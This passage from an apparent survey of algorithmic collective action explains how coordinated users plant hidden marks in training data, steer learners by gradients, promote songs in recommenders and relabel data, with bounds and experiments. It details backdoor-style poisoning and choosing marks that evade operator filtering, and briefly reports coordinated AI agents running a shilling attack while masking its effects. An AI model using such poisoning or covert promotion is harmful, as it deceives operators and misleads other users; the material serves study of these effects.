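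Some of this slack arises because their method has to allow for unlucky samples. It required a sizeable collective even to secure the grade Excellent, which the marked cars were already getting. Some also comes from averaging over marked inputs, as Hardt and colleagues do. Gauthier and colleagues proved a tighter bound by treating each marked input separately. Each input has its own threshold, so success rises in steps as the collective grows past each one.

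*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on a model's errors after someone alters part of its data. It concludes that an attack works poorly on marked inputs when the altered share is too small.

The CV experiment also shows that a collective can need more than the formula suggests. No other CV contained the dash, so $\xi$ was zero, and the formula then promises complete success to a collective of any size, even a single person. In fact success rose along an S-shaped curve as the collective grew. The explanation is probably that $\varepsilon$ describes the learner's error on marked inputs, and a model that gets 97 per cent of its decisions right overall may still know almost nothing about a kind of CV that it has seen five times. (Gauthier and colleagues also found a mistake in the original proof for imperfect learners. Hardt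 and colleagues corrected it by measuring $\varepsilon$ separately at each input, as in the bounds above.)

It is also unclear whether the share of the data or the number of examples matters more. Hardt and colleagues always trained on 25,000 CVs, so their results can't show whether a collective on a platform with a million freelancers would need 125 members or 5,000.

Both the theory and the experiment draw the collective's members at random from the whole population, but real collectives form among people with something in common. Gauthier and colleagues point out, for example, that opponents of SUVs probably have little data on SUVs to contribute. A collective of only web developers would put the mark only in web developers' CVs, so the model might not respond to the mark in other people's CVs.

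### Using the mark without losing it

Members benefit from planting a mark in their CVs only if the CVs that the finished model reads also contain it. If the platform reads only the CVs it already holds, members don't need to do anything more. If it asks for a new form or converts every CV to plain text, they may have trained the model to respond to a mark they can no longer send.

Even when the collective gets the prediction it wants, it may not earn any money from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple model in which a favourable prediction adds an amount $\beta$ to what a person earns. If the mark doesn't put clients off, the average member gains at least $S(\alpha)\beta$, where $S(\alpha)$ is the collective's success rate. At a success rate of 90 per cent, a tag worth 200 euros a month would thus bring in at least 180 euros a month for the average member. A tag that clients ignore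 is worth nothing, however reliably the collective can produce it.

The most fragile assumption is that the operator doesn't look for the mark. A hundred CVs with the same odd symbol after every 20 words are easy to find, and the operator can delete the symbol from all CVs without losing any useful information. Hardt and colleagues have subtler marks in mind, such as invisible watermarks in videos or small changes in syntax. But Kulynych argues in *Who Owns Robustness?* that an arms race over defences "structurally favors the system owner". The CV case somewhat supports this, because members must choose a mark before they know how the operator will clean the data.

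They could choose a more ordinary mark, such as a turn of phrase that 1 per cent of freelancers already use. It would attract less suspicion, and the operator could not delete it without altering other people's CVs. But the group size that guarantees 90 per cent success would rise from a fraction of a per cent to about 9 per cent of the data, or 2,250 of the 25,000 CVs. That many people would find it much harder to keep the plan secret.

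## What makes a learner easier or harder to steer

Planting a mark in the data changes how a model responds to one kind of input, but a collective may want to change the whole model, such as by giving a loan scorer weights that produce higher scores. The operator chooses how the learner updates its weights from examples, and that choice partly determines whether the collective can get the model it wants.

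### Holding a model in place

An example's gradient points in the direction that raises its loss fastest. The learner moves the opposite way, so each example in effect pulls the model towards a lower loss on that example. If the loss is strictly *convex*, curving upwards everywhere like a bowl, the pulls cancel out at only one model, and the learner will choose that one.

A collective can therefore get a target model $\theta^*$ by making the pulls cancel there, which Hardt and colleagues call the *gradient-neutralising strategy*. Let $\|g_0\|$ be the strength of the average pull from ordinary data at the target, and $\|g'\|$ the strength of the average pull that members can produce in the opposite direction. The two sides balance when $\alpha\|g'\|=(1-\alpha)\|g_0\|$, so the critical mass for reaching the target exactly is at most

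$$\alpha^*\le\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g'\|+\|g_0\|}.$$

If ordinary data pull on the learner with strength 0.1 and a collective's data can pull with strength 0.9, a collective with 10 per cent of the data has enough to offset the rest.

Suppose a learner takes the mean of people's reports, ordinary reports average 4, and a collective wants the result to be 5. With squared loss, ordinary reports pull an estimate of 5 down with an average strength of 2, while a member who reports 16 pulls it up with a strength of 22. The collective therefore needs 2/(2 + 22) of the data, or one contributor in twelve. Eleven reports averaging 4 and one of 16 have a mean of 5, which confirms the result. If members can report 104, they need only 1 per cent of the data. A median would resist this kind of exaggeration.

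The bound also explains why rare marks are so easy to plant. Ordinary data only weakly push training away from a model that already fits them fairly well. In a linear model, the weight on a word that no ordinary CV contains doesn't affect the loss on those CVs, so they don't push that weight away from any value.

A collective below the critical mass can still move the model part of the way to its target. With 5 per cent of the data in the example above, the leftover pull at the target is $0.95\times0.1-0.05\times0.9=0.05$, half of what it would be without a collective. Hardt and colleagues prove that the model ends up no further from the target than this leftover pull divided by $\mu$, a measure of how sharply the loss curves. A collective with 20 per cent of the data needs only half its members to change their data to reach the target.

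Members of a group may care about how much they gain rather than about reaching a particular model. Hardt and colleagues show that the critical mass for a given gain is smaller when the first small changes to the model bring large benefits. A group that wants slightly better loan terms for many people may need fewer members than one that wants to change the whole scoring rule.

It can be hard to find data that moves the model in the needed direction. In many linear models, an example's gradient is its features multiplied by the difference between the prediction and the label. Members can choose features that point in the needed direction and a label on the right side of the prediction, but the resulting example may not look like any real CV or loan record. The theorem assumes that they can submit it.

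### Steering step by step

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the pulls may cancel at many different models. Cancelling them at the target therefore doesn't ensure that the learner will reach it, and the collective has to guide the learner there during training.

At step $t$, the learner moves from $\theta_t$ against the average gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size $\eta$. In the *gradient-control strategy*, members supply data with the average gradient

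$$g'(\theta_t)=-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,g_0(\theta_t)+\xi(\theta_t-\theta^*),$$

where $g_0(\theta_t)$ is now the average gradient of ordinary data at the current model and $\xi$ is a positive number. The first term cancels the influence of the ordinary data. The second moves the model towards the target, so that

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*=(1-\eta\alpha\xi)(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

If $\eta\alpha\xi=0.01$, each step removes 1 per cent of the remaining distance. About 37 per cent is left after 100 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500.

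A small collective needs data that produces very large gradients to steer a model to its target. A group with 10 per cent of the data needs a gradient nine times as large as the one from everyone else's data just to cancel it, and a group with 1 per cent needs one 99 times as large. Hardt and colleagues therefore guarantee success only if members can find suitable data at every point on the straight line from the starting model to the target, which is easiest where the gradients from everyone else's data are small.

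Hardt and colleagues also assume that the collective sees the current model and can change its data before every update. This is realistic in *federated learning*, where many devices or organisations train a shared model together and receive each new version, but not for freelancers, who upload a CV once and cannot see the thousands of updates that follow. The experiments tested only planted marks, so the result on step-by-step control shows only what is possible in principle.

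### Learners that give hard examples more weight

The theory of planting and erasing signals describes a learner only by its error. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) show in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that this leaves out a lot, because learners also differ in how much weight they give different examples.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group without raising the average much. *Distributionally robust* training is meant to prevent this by giving more weight to examples that the model handles badly. One such method, Just Train Twice (JTT), first trains a rough model, then trains again with $\lambda$ times the weight on every example that the first model got wrong.

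A collective's examples are often among the ones that the rough model gets wrong. If its error rate is $e_C$ on the collective's examples and $e$ on all examples, the collective's *effective size* in the second round is

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\alpha\,\frac{\lambda e_C+1-e_C}{\lambda e+1-e}.$$

As an invented example, let $\lambda=20$ and $e=0.1$. A collective with 2 per cent of the data is too small for the rough model to learn its mark, so suppose $e_C=0.9$. Its effective size is then about 12.5 per cent. A collective with 20 per cent is large enough for the rough model to learn its mark, so suppose $e_C=0.02$. Its effective size falls to about 9.5 per cent, which is less than the smaller collective's.

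Ben-Dov and colleagues found this reversal in experiments with JTT and a similar method called Learning from Failure. They used an artificial dataset of points in a square and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the photographs, the collective's members added a pattern too faint to see. Small collectives had more success against the robust learners than against ordinary training, while large ones had less. The change came when the collective controlled about 20 per cent of the data for the points and about 10 per cent for the photographs. A large collective facing a robust learner might therefore do better if some members left their data unchanged.

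A third method, CVaR-DRO, keeps shifting weight to whatever the current model does worst on. The model never settles, so the operator has to decide when to stop by checking accuracy on *validation data*, which are examples kept out of the fitting. In a test on bird photographs, a collective supplied 30 per cent of the training data, and its success swung between very low and very high from one pass to the next. When the validation data contained nothing from the collective and the operator stopped at the highest accuracy, the collective had no success. When the collective also contributed to the validation data, its share of that data affected its success more than its share of the training data did.

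Ordinary training was much less sensitive to validation data. On CIFAR-10, a collective with 10 per cent of the training data succeeded almost completely, while one with 0.1 per cent never got above 40 per cent success, even when it controlled all the validation data.

### Learners that prefer simple patterns

Neural networks trained by gradient steps tend to learn simple patterns first and may never learn complicated ones that add little. Ben-Dov and colleagues tested how this affects collectives in three small experiments.

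In one experiment, the learner could separate two classes of points with a single cut from left to right or several cuts from top to bottom. The collective wanted all points in the lower half to get the target label. It did better when the top-to-bottom pattern needed more cuts, because the learner then relied on the left-to-right pattern and ignored the evidence that contradicted the collective. The effect was modest, with success rates of roughly 35 to 55 per cent for collectives that controlled up to a quarter of the data.

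Another experiment paired photographs of cars and trucks with handwritten digits. The photograph determined the label, and the researchers varied how well the digit also predicted it. The collective put its signal in the photograph and did worse when the digit was a good predictor, because the learner could ignore the photographs.

These two results suggest opposite effects. A learner that neglects part of the input is easier to steer if it neglects evidence there that would compete with the collective's signal, but harder to steer if it neglects the signal too. A collective would need to know a lot about the data and the training to predict which effect will be larger.

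The last experiment, which is easier to apply, used a true pattern of many narrow strips with alternating labels. The collective taught a simple left-right rule unrelated to the true labels. The more strips there were, the smaller the collective needed to be. A learner that stops early will have learned the simple rule but not yet the strips. This agrees with the CV experiment, in which random labels made a mark easier to plant by weakening the evidence against it.

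### Clipping and noise

Operators sometimes train models with *differential privacy*, a guarantee that nobody can tell much about any one person from the finished model. Formally, take two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one person's record. For any set $S$ of possible models, a private learner $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta.$$

In this formula $\varepsilon$ is the *privacy loss*, not the learner's error, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon=1$, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=15$, the factor is over three million, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

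At each training step, the usual method shortens, or *clips*, any example's gradient that is longer than a maximum length $C$, then adds random noise to the sum. Clipping limits how hard each member of a collective can pull the model. If the limit in the example with strengths 0.1 and 0.9 were 0.3, and the ordinary pull stayed the same, the collective would need 25 per cent of the data instead of 10. The noise then pushes the model in random directions, away from any target. An organiser can reduce members' mistakes, which *Sync or Sink* treats as another kind of noise, but cannot control the noise added during training.

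Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, extended the theorem on step-by-step control to private training. With high probability, the distance between the model and the collective's target after $T$ steps is at most

$$(1-\eta B)^T\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|+\frac{\sigma C}{b}\,\Gamma_T\,\Delta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $B$ grows with the size of the collective, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $b$ is the smallest number of examples in any step. As training continues, the first part shrinks to zero, but the second remains because $\Gamma_T$ approaches $1/B$ and each step adds noise. A larger collective makes the second part smaller. Raising the clipping limit $C$ lets members influence the model more, but it also makes the method add more noise.

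The theorem still assumes that members adapt at every update, and it also assumes that they know something about the clipping. It is loose for large models because the factor $\Delta$ is roughly the square root of the number of parameters, or about 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. It shows that the guarantee gets weaker under privacy, but it does not prove that every collective does worse.

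The experiments are better evidence that stricter privacy makes a model harder to steer. Solanki and colleagues planted marks in the same freelancers' CVs that Hardt and colleagues had used, in CIFAR-10, in images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and in records of a bank's clients. They trained models without privacy and at six levels of privacy loss from 15 down to 1, the strictest, with three random starts for each setting. On all four datasets, a collective needed a larger share of the data for near-perfect success when privacy was stricter. The pattern held with other clipping limits.

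Privacy also lowered the operator's accuracy, by amounts that varied widely. These figures use a clipping limit set at the median gradient length.

| Dataset | No privacy | $\varepsilon=15$ | $\varepsilon=5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| MNIST | 100% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| CVs | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank clients | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't use differential privacy to block a collective's influence without making its model uncompetitive. The CIFAR-10 results support this, although a tighter clipping limit raised accuracy to 73 per cent at $\varepsilon=15$ and 57 per cent at $\varepsilon=1$. So do the CV results, where the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions rose from 4 to 14 per cent. The bank data don't, because even the strictest privacy setting lowered performance by only two percentage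 points. An operator with simple tables of customer records might therefore be able to weaken collectives this way with very little loss of performance.

### Privacy for one person, influence for many

Users may reasonably want both privacy and influence over the models trained on their data. Differential privacy protects privacy by limiting how much any one record can affect the model, but this can also weaken a collective's influence, which comes from its members' individual records.

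The formal guarantee weakens as groups grow, however. A learner with privacy loss $\varepsilon$ for one person has a loss of up to $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the guarantee allows 100 people to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, which is no limit in practice. A large enough collective can therefore still steer the learner, but it has to recruit more people than it would if the learner were not private.

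Solanki and colleagues use a simple cost model to ask what privacy level $\varepsilon$ each side would prefer. The firm's cost is $v_a/\varepsilon$ for lost accuracy plus $N(e^{\varepsilon}-1)E$ for the risk of exposing $N$ people, where $E$ is the most harm that exposure could do to one person. The collective's cost is $v_m/\varepsilon$ for recruiting enough members to overcome the noise plus $\alpha N(e^{\varepsilon}-1)E$ for the risk to its own members. As $\varepsilon$ rises, each total falls at first and then increases steeply, so each side prefers the $\varepsilon$ at which its total is lowest.

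The illustration uses $v_a=95$, $v_m=350$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $E=0.01$. With 1,000 contributors, the firm's cost would be lowest at a privacy loss of about 1.5, and the collective's at about 3.4. The constants are arbitrary, and nobody has measured whether recruiting costs follow this formula. But the model is useful for showing that a collective doesn't always want less privacy. Members who have altered their data may have good reason to fear identification.

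Solanki and colleagues suggest that people might even be more willing to join if they believed that privacy protection would hide what they did. That belief would be partly mistaken, because in this kind of training the operator still holds the original records, and the noise protects people only from those who see the finished model. A platform that wanted to punish freelancers for marking their CVs could search the CVs.

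Operators might also give privacy as their reason for using a training method when their real reason is that it weakens collectives. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence of this, but they cite cases in which large technology firms used privacy to justify shutting out competitors, and research on how employers can use privacy law to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives during bargaining.

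Many operators first train a model without differential privacy and apply it only in fine-tuning, as Solanki and colleagues did for the CVs and CIFAR-10. Clipping and noise then do not protect against a signal in the earlier data. Researchers do not yet know at which stage of training a collective has the most influence.

### What members can work out before they act

Altering data can get a person into trouble with a platform, so members will want to know their chances of success beforehand. The formulas for critical mass depend on facts about the whole population, which people outside the company usually lack. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* shows how members can estimate these facts by pooling their own unaltered data. They also need to know how many people contribute data in total.

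Suppose that $n$ of the platform's $N$ contributors want to plant a signal, and that the learner is ideal. For each marked input $x$, the members calculate $p(x)$, the share of their altered examples that would fall on $x$. From their original data they estimate $\Delta(x)$, the lead that the most common rival label has over the target label at $x$, as a share of all examples. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the target label wins at every $x$ for which

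$$\frac{n}{N}\bigl(p(x)-2R(n)\bigr)>\frac{N-n}{N}\bigl(\Delta(x)+2R(n)+2R(N-n)\bigr).$$

The term $R(k)$ allows for bad luck in a sample of $k$ people and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The guaranteed success rate is the share of the members' marked examples that pass this test, minus two more small allowances for bad luck.

In their simulated data on three million cars, for example, 208,871 cars already carried the mark, spread over five countries. For the largest of these countries, 58,083 cars were graded Excellent and 4,619 were graded Poor, so Excellent led by 53,464 cars, or about 1.8 per cent of all cars. If 44 per cent of the members' examples fall on that country, as 44 per cent of the marked cars did, and there is no random variation, the grade flips to Poor once the collective has about 3.9 per cent of the data. For one other country, where Poor was already more common,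 about 2 per cent is enough.

That fits the simulation's figure of just under 5 per cent. When members could not change the grades they submitted, a collective seemed to need most of the data to make much difference for Average or Poor, because so few marked cars had those grades.

For some aims, members must use the pooled data to learn what to submit as well as whether it will work. To keep the marked cars from being graded Excellent, the collective should push whichever other grade is already most common for each country. Gauthier and colleagues identified that grade using data from 2,000 randomly chosen members. Using fewer members led to erratic choices, while using more left too few to estimate the chance of success. Choosing the grade by country gave a better guarantee than pushing one grade everywhere, though always pushing Good did nearly as well.

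The allowances for luck depend on the number of members, not their share, so 10 per cent of two million contributors can guarantee more than 10 per cent of half a million. Gauthier and colleagues infer that larger platforms may be more exposed. But the result is mainly about what members can be sure of. In planting, members need no estimates to choose their data, so the same share is not much more powerful on a larger platform. It is also harder to assemble, since 10 per cent of two million is 200,000 people.

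The bound also includes a term for the learner's error, which members can't estimate from their own data and which the experiments set to zero. A group that assumes an ideal learner may turn out to be too small, as in the CV experiment. Other groups may also be altering data at the same time. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* gives bounds that each group can compute while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

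### What resistance costs the operator

Filtering is the easiest defence when the mark is conspicuous, such as a dash after every twenty words. For subtler signals, the operator needs a rule for what looks abnormal, and data from minorities often look abnormal too. Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for the People, by the People*, study minorities that coordinate to relabel their own data so that a model treats them more fairly. The researchers note that firms' own remedies for bias usually reduce accuracy and need the firm's agreement. A filter that discards labels at odds with the majority's would remove the labels these minorities changed.

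Operators adopt robust training so that a model will work for small groups. Methods such as JTT do this by giving more weight to unusual examples, regardless of why they are unusual. Robust training therefore weakens large collectives and strengthens small ones, which are the easiest to organise.

Operators can also penalise complicated models more heavily. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which this generally made classifiers harder to poison but slightly less accurate on clean data. Privacy noise can reduce accuracy far more, and Solanki and colleagues cite research showing that the loss can fall on minority groups. This is probably because a model fits rare cases badly at first, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them more.

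Using validation data that the collective had not manipulated stopped it completely in the experiment with CVaR-DRO, but had little effect under ordinary training. The operator would have to get such data from somewhere other than its users, for instance by paying people to label examples. It would then choose the model that best suits those people, who may disagree with the users about what a good answer is.

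## Whether steering a model harms its other users

Defences like these are worth their cost only if a steered model serves people worse than the one the operator would otherwise have had. There is a short argument that it must:

1. The operator wants a model that performs well on the base distribution.
2. It can fit the model only to the data it observes.
3. Contributors have changed what it observes.
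4. The model is therefore worse by the operator's own standard.

### How much worse

The conclusion follows only if the learner finds the best model for the data it receives. Let $L_0(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on the base distribution, and $L^*(f)$ its average loss on a collective's altered data. The learner picks the model $\hat f$ that minimises $(1-\alpha)L_0(f)+\alpha L^*(f)$, while the operator would prefer $f_0$, which minimises $L_0$ alone. By definition, $\hat f$ can't beat $f_0$ on the base distribution. But it must do at least as well as $f_0$ on the mixture, and this limits the damage:

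$$L_0(\hat f)-L_0(f_0)\le\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\bigl(L^*(f_0)-L^*(\hat f)\bigr).$$

If the loss counts errors, the bracket is at most 1, so a collective with 1 per cent of the data can raise the error rate by at most about one percentage point. Squared loss gives no such protection, which is why one person who reported 16 could drag the mean of five reports from 4 to 6. (Most classifiers minimise a smoother substitute for the error count, so for them the limit is only a guide.)

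A rise of one percentage point in the error rate is an average across all users. If the extra errors all fall on a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, the model could be wrong about everyone in that group.

Performance on the base distribution is also an incomplete measure of what an operator wants. If freelancers plant a dash that no other CV contains, the model can handle ordinary CVs as well as before. But when those freelancers submit new CVs with the dash, clients looking for a database administrator find people who aren't one. A test on unaltered data would not detect this, or the problem that arises later when the operator uses data from strategic users to judge a new algorithm.

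An operator also doesn't have to train its model on all the data it receives. *SemanticShield* (2025), for example, uses language models to audit a recommender's data for fake profiles. But such an audit will not help much against real users with real playlists, who may have changed very little in them.

### One song per playlist

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, measured what such users can achieve and how this affects everyone else. They used the recommender that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, which suggests songs to follow those already in a playlist. They trained it on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, a collection of playlists that American users made between 2010 and 2017, and set aside 20,000 playlists for validation and testing.

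The collective consists of fans who want the service to recommend a new song to strangers. Each fan adds the song once to one playlist and changes nothing else, so the playlist's owner would still want to listen to it. The fans can choose only where in the playlist to put the song.

To compare collectives of different sizes, the researchers divided the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song by the share of training playlists that contained it. They call this ratio *amplification*. At an amplification of 1, the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training data.

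| Where members put the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same early position in every playlist | 0 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.07 |
| A random position | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Next to a rarely used song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

With the best placement, about 200 playlists in a million were enough for the model to recommend the song for roughly one test playlist in 220. The highest amplification was about 25, or some 40 times the figure for an average song that was equally common in the data. (The paper's introduction says that as few as 60 playlists can achieve this, while its results give the figure for 0.025 per cent of the data, which is about 250.)

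Placement matters so much because the model recommends only a fixed number of songs. A song that ranks just below that number isn't recommended at all, so evidence that it fits a few kinds of playlist very well helps it more than weak evidence that it fits many. Nearly half the tracks in the dataset occur only once, so the model has hardly any other evidence about what should follow them. The fans exploit the same weakness as freelancers who plant a rare mark, except that the fans don't need to control the playlists of the people who receive the recommendation. Few strangers will have the same rare track in their playlists, so the model presumably extends the association to similar tracks.

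Members need only a rough idea of which songs are rare. A collective with 1 per cent of the playlists got more than 85 per cent of the full effect by using public stream counts from 2024, even though the playlists were made at least seven years earlier.

Larger collectives did better by placing the song near popular tracks. With 2 per cent of the playlists, they reached an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended one song for about a fifth of all test playlists.

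### What the other listeners and artists lost

To measure the harm to listeners, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner hid the later part of each test playlist and counted a recommended song as relevant if it appeared there. Even when a collective controlled more than 3 per cent of the playlists, the loss of quality was smaller than it would have been if the promoted song had displaced a relevant one in 15 per cent of the cases in which the model recommended it. Members' own recommendations were as good as before.

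This is reassuring, but partly because the measure can miss harm to listeners. In one of the tests, only 28 per cent of the unmanipulated model's recommendations counted as relevant, even with some credit for matching the artist. Most of the songs that the promoted song could displace therefore had no value by this measure, though listeners might have enjoyed discovering some of them. The measure can also overstate harm, because it gives the promoted song no credit even with listeners who would like it. When the researchers counted the song as relevant for everyone, the collective appeared to improve the recommender.

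The number of recommendations is fixed, so promoting one song means recommending others less. The promoted song took places from songs at every level of popularity, but no other song's recommendations changed nearly as much. The researchers give the example of a song that earns $40 from 10,000 streams. An amplification of 25 might raise that to $1,000, but if people listen no more than before, other artists lose 240,000 streams between them. Each artist may lose too few streams to notice, which makes the loss easier to bear but also harder to object to.

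### Fake profiles and fake reviews

A seller without fans can promote an item with fake user profiles, whose ratings and likes then enter a recommender's training data. Security researchers call this *shilling*, and it is highly profitable according to *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024). The survey also describes a variant, random vandalism, in which the fake profiles are meant to make the recommender less useful to everybody. The argument about the operator's objective applies to this variant without refinement, because its purpose is to cause damage.

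A seller who only wants to promote a product has no reason to damage the other recommendations, and has some reason to preserve them, because a drop in quality might alert the operator. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Vo and Nguyen, 2026) reports that a coordinated group of AI agents promoted a target item more effectively than earlier methods while better preserving the quality of ordinary recommendations. So the small loss of accuracy in the playlist experiment can't by itself show that a campaign is benign, because a competent fraud would also cause little loss of accuracy.

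To tell whether steering a model harms its other users, one has to measure what happens to people who follow its recommendations. Studies of fake reviews do this, although fake reviews mislead the shoppers who read them as well as any system that uses them to rank products. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues asked 10,000 people in the United Kingdom to choose products on a site resembling Amazon. Fake reviews made them more likely to pick lower-quality products, with an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A short lesson about fake reviews reduced that loss by 44 per cent.

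*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) identified Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews and surveyed shoppers about how common they thought the practice was. Shoppers can lose by believing a fake review and buying a bad product, or by distrusting honest reviews and missing a good one. Either effect can also help shoppers, for instance by forcing honest sellers to cut their prices. But in the paper's simulations, fake reviews left consumers worse off overall, mainly because they bought worse products. The fake reviews also hurt Amazon and shifted sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones.

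The harm to other users probably depends more on how much they risk by following a recommendation, and how easily they can check it, than on the size of the collective or its effect on average accuracy. A listener can skip an unwanted song after ten seconds, while a shopper misled by a fake review finds out only after paying. Adding a tag for a skill one lacks is closer to a fake review than to a fan's playlist, because a client may not discover the truth until the work goes wrong.

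### Minorities that relabel their own data

Some collectives set out to correct a model. In their study of minorities, Ben-Dov and colleagues consider a firm that minimises its average error and has little reason to care how the errors are distributed. They measure unfairness with *equalized odds*, a standard measure that compares how often the model gives the favourable answer to each of two groups. It averages the gap between the groups among people whose true label is favourable and the gap among people whose true label is unfavourable. If the gaps are 20 and 6 percentage points, the unfairness is 0.13.

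The minority tries to erase the signal of group membership. Ideally, each member would submit the label they would have had in the majority. Nobody knows that label, so members estimate it, for example with a model trained only on the majority's data. The members with unfavourable labels who seem most likely to have had favourable ones in the majority then change their labels. *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*, the researchers' own summary, gives a toy example in which changing six labels reduced a classifier's unfairness by more than 75 per cent, with a negligible increase in errors.

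On real data, including criminal records, census incomes and online comments, the benefit grew as more of the minority took part and levelled off at about 30 per cent participation. Choosing whose labels to change worked better than changing labels at random. Minority members with data on only ten people from the majority could still get a similar balance between fairness and accuracy, though they sometimes had to change more labels.

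The firm's own methods can remove the measured unfairness completely, which a minority acting alone can't do, but they cause many more errors. In one constructed case, the classifier ends up perfect for the majority and no better than chance for the minority, even if every minority member with an unfavourable label changes it. Past a certain number of label changes, unfairness rose again because the disadvantage had begun to move to the majority.

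Ben-Dov and colleagues count errors against the original labels of people in the test data. By this standard, which is the operator's, the minority does slight harm. But the original labels may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a firm trains a model to recognise skills from CVs, and the model overlooks people who learned their skills informally. Someone who has managed shifts in a shop and now lists "management" is making the data more accurate, so the steered model may identify people's skills more accurately while scoring worse on the firm's test. A member who lacks the skill and changes the label anyway makes the data less accurate.

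### Users who act for somebody else

Fedorova and colleagues study people who alter their data to benefit others. In their survey, 32 of the 100 respondents had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. The researchers were inspired by TikTok readers who organised to engage with books by marginalised authors because they believed the algorithm was suppressing them.

In the researchers' model, this can improve a recommender by the operator's own standard. The service can't learn every user's opinion of every item, so it summarises the ratings by their strongest patterns and drops the rest. Suppose 100 readers like only a popular book and 4 like only a niche one, and each gives their favourite a rating of 1. Each group forms a pattern, whose strength is its *singular value*. Here that is the square root of the number of readers in the group, so the strengths are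 10 and 2. If the service drops every pattern of strength 3 or less, it learns nothing about the niche readers and recommends the popular book to all 104 people.

Suppose that 40 members of the majority rate the niche book 0.5, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 3.1, so the service keeps it and everyone gets the book they like. The false ratings don't harm the majority because they still rate the popular book higher.

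Too much help can undo the benefit. If all 100 majority readers give the niche book 0.5, the strength falls to about 1.8 and the niche readers get the popular book again. This happens because the ratings of the two books have become so similar that the service treats one as a weaker copy of the other.

The short argument fails here because the learner was not already finding the best model. It had been discarding true information, which the false data caused it to keep. Fedorova and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions nobody gets a worse recommendation and some people get a better one. An operator that wants accurate recommendations therefore gains. An operator that wants engagement also gains, but that result is nearly true by definition, since the researchers measure engagement by adding up the ratings and the collective has raised some of them.

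They also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to recommend young-adult books, and chose ten books by lesser-known authors that it rarely recommended to the right people. They then took 80 per cent of the users who favoured the most popular books, added one of the ten books to each user's history, along with earlier books by some of the same authors, and trained the model again.

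Interested readers became much more likely to get the recommendation. For one author, the share who got it rose from 2 in 21 to all 21, and for another from 58 to 96 per cent. Accuracy over all users fell by at most 0.2 per cent. This small drop means less than it seems to, because a pair of recommendations counted as a success if either was right, and the original model already met that standard 98.8 per cent of the time. Each book also had only 10 to 26 interested readers in the test. Recruiting 80 per cent of mainstream readers would be very hard, though the researchers expect that fewer would be enough.

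### Whose objective counts

Most of these measurements use the operator's goal as the standard. Someone who thinks the goal is bad will not mind if the operator falls short of it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* argues that firms typically optimise models for accuracy and efficiency rather than for what society expects of them. It cites an algorithm that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra support. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for need, so fewer Black patients received help. If patients had made its cost predictions less accurate, the operator would have counted that as a loss, but the patients might have received better care.

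Music recommendation has a milder version of this problem. Before any collective intervened, 80 per cent of the recommender's suggestions went to 10 per cent of the artists. A measure that rewards matching existing playlists tends to favour music that people already know, so a model that recommends newcomers may score worse and still be better for music.

This objection shows that a loss for the operator is not necessarily a loss for the public, but it does not show that the public gained. A collective represents only its members, just as a rater who slants a judgement of a chatbot's answers represents only themselves. The fans did not ask other listeners, or the artists whose places they took. Users in the majority have no say in how many labels a minority changes.

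A group's success also has little to do with whether its cause is good. The bounds in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, like those for a single collective, depend on factors such as the group's size and the strength of the data against it, so they would be the same for a group promoting a fraud. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use the same placement to become even more popular, and that one person with many playlists could use it for private ends. Ben-Dov and colleagues also warn of malicious groups and suggest that regulation may be necessary.

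In the playlist figures, small collectives get more recommendations per member, but large ones still get far more in total. A technique that helps an unknown artist against an unorganised majority may therefore help a star much more once the star's fans adopt it.

Defenders of collectives can fairly answer that operators also represent only themselves, and that listeners didn't vote for Deezer's algorithm either. So a collective isn't illegitimate merely because nobody elected it. But operators are easier to hold accountable. People who dislike what a recommender does know which company to complain to, and a regulator knows whom to investigate. If a few hundred strangers have rearranged their playlists, the people affected may never learn that anything happened.

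A collective could announce what it is doing, as the readers on TikTok did, so that other users could object or organise a campaign of their own. But the operator would also learn what to filter out, so groups that depend on a hidden mark have the most to lose from an announcement.

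## Withholding data, free riding and rival groups

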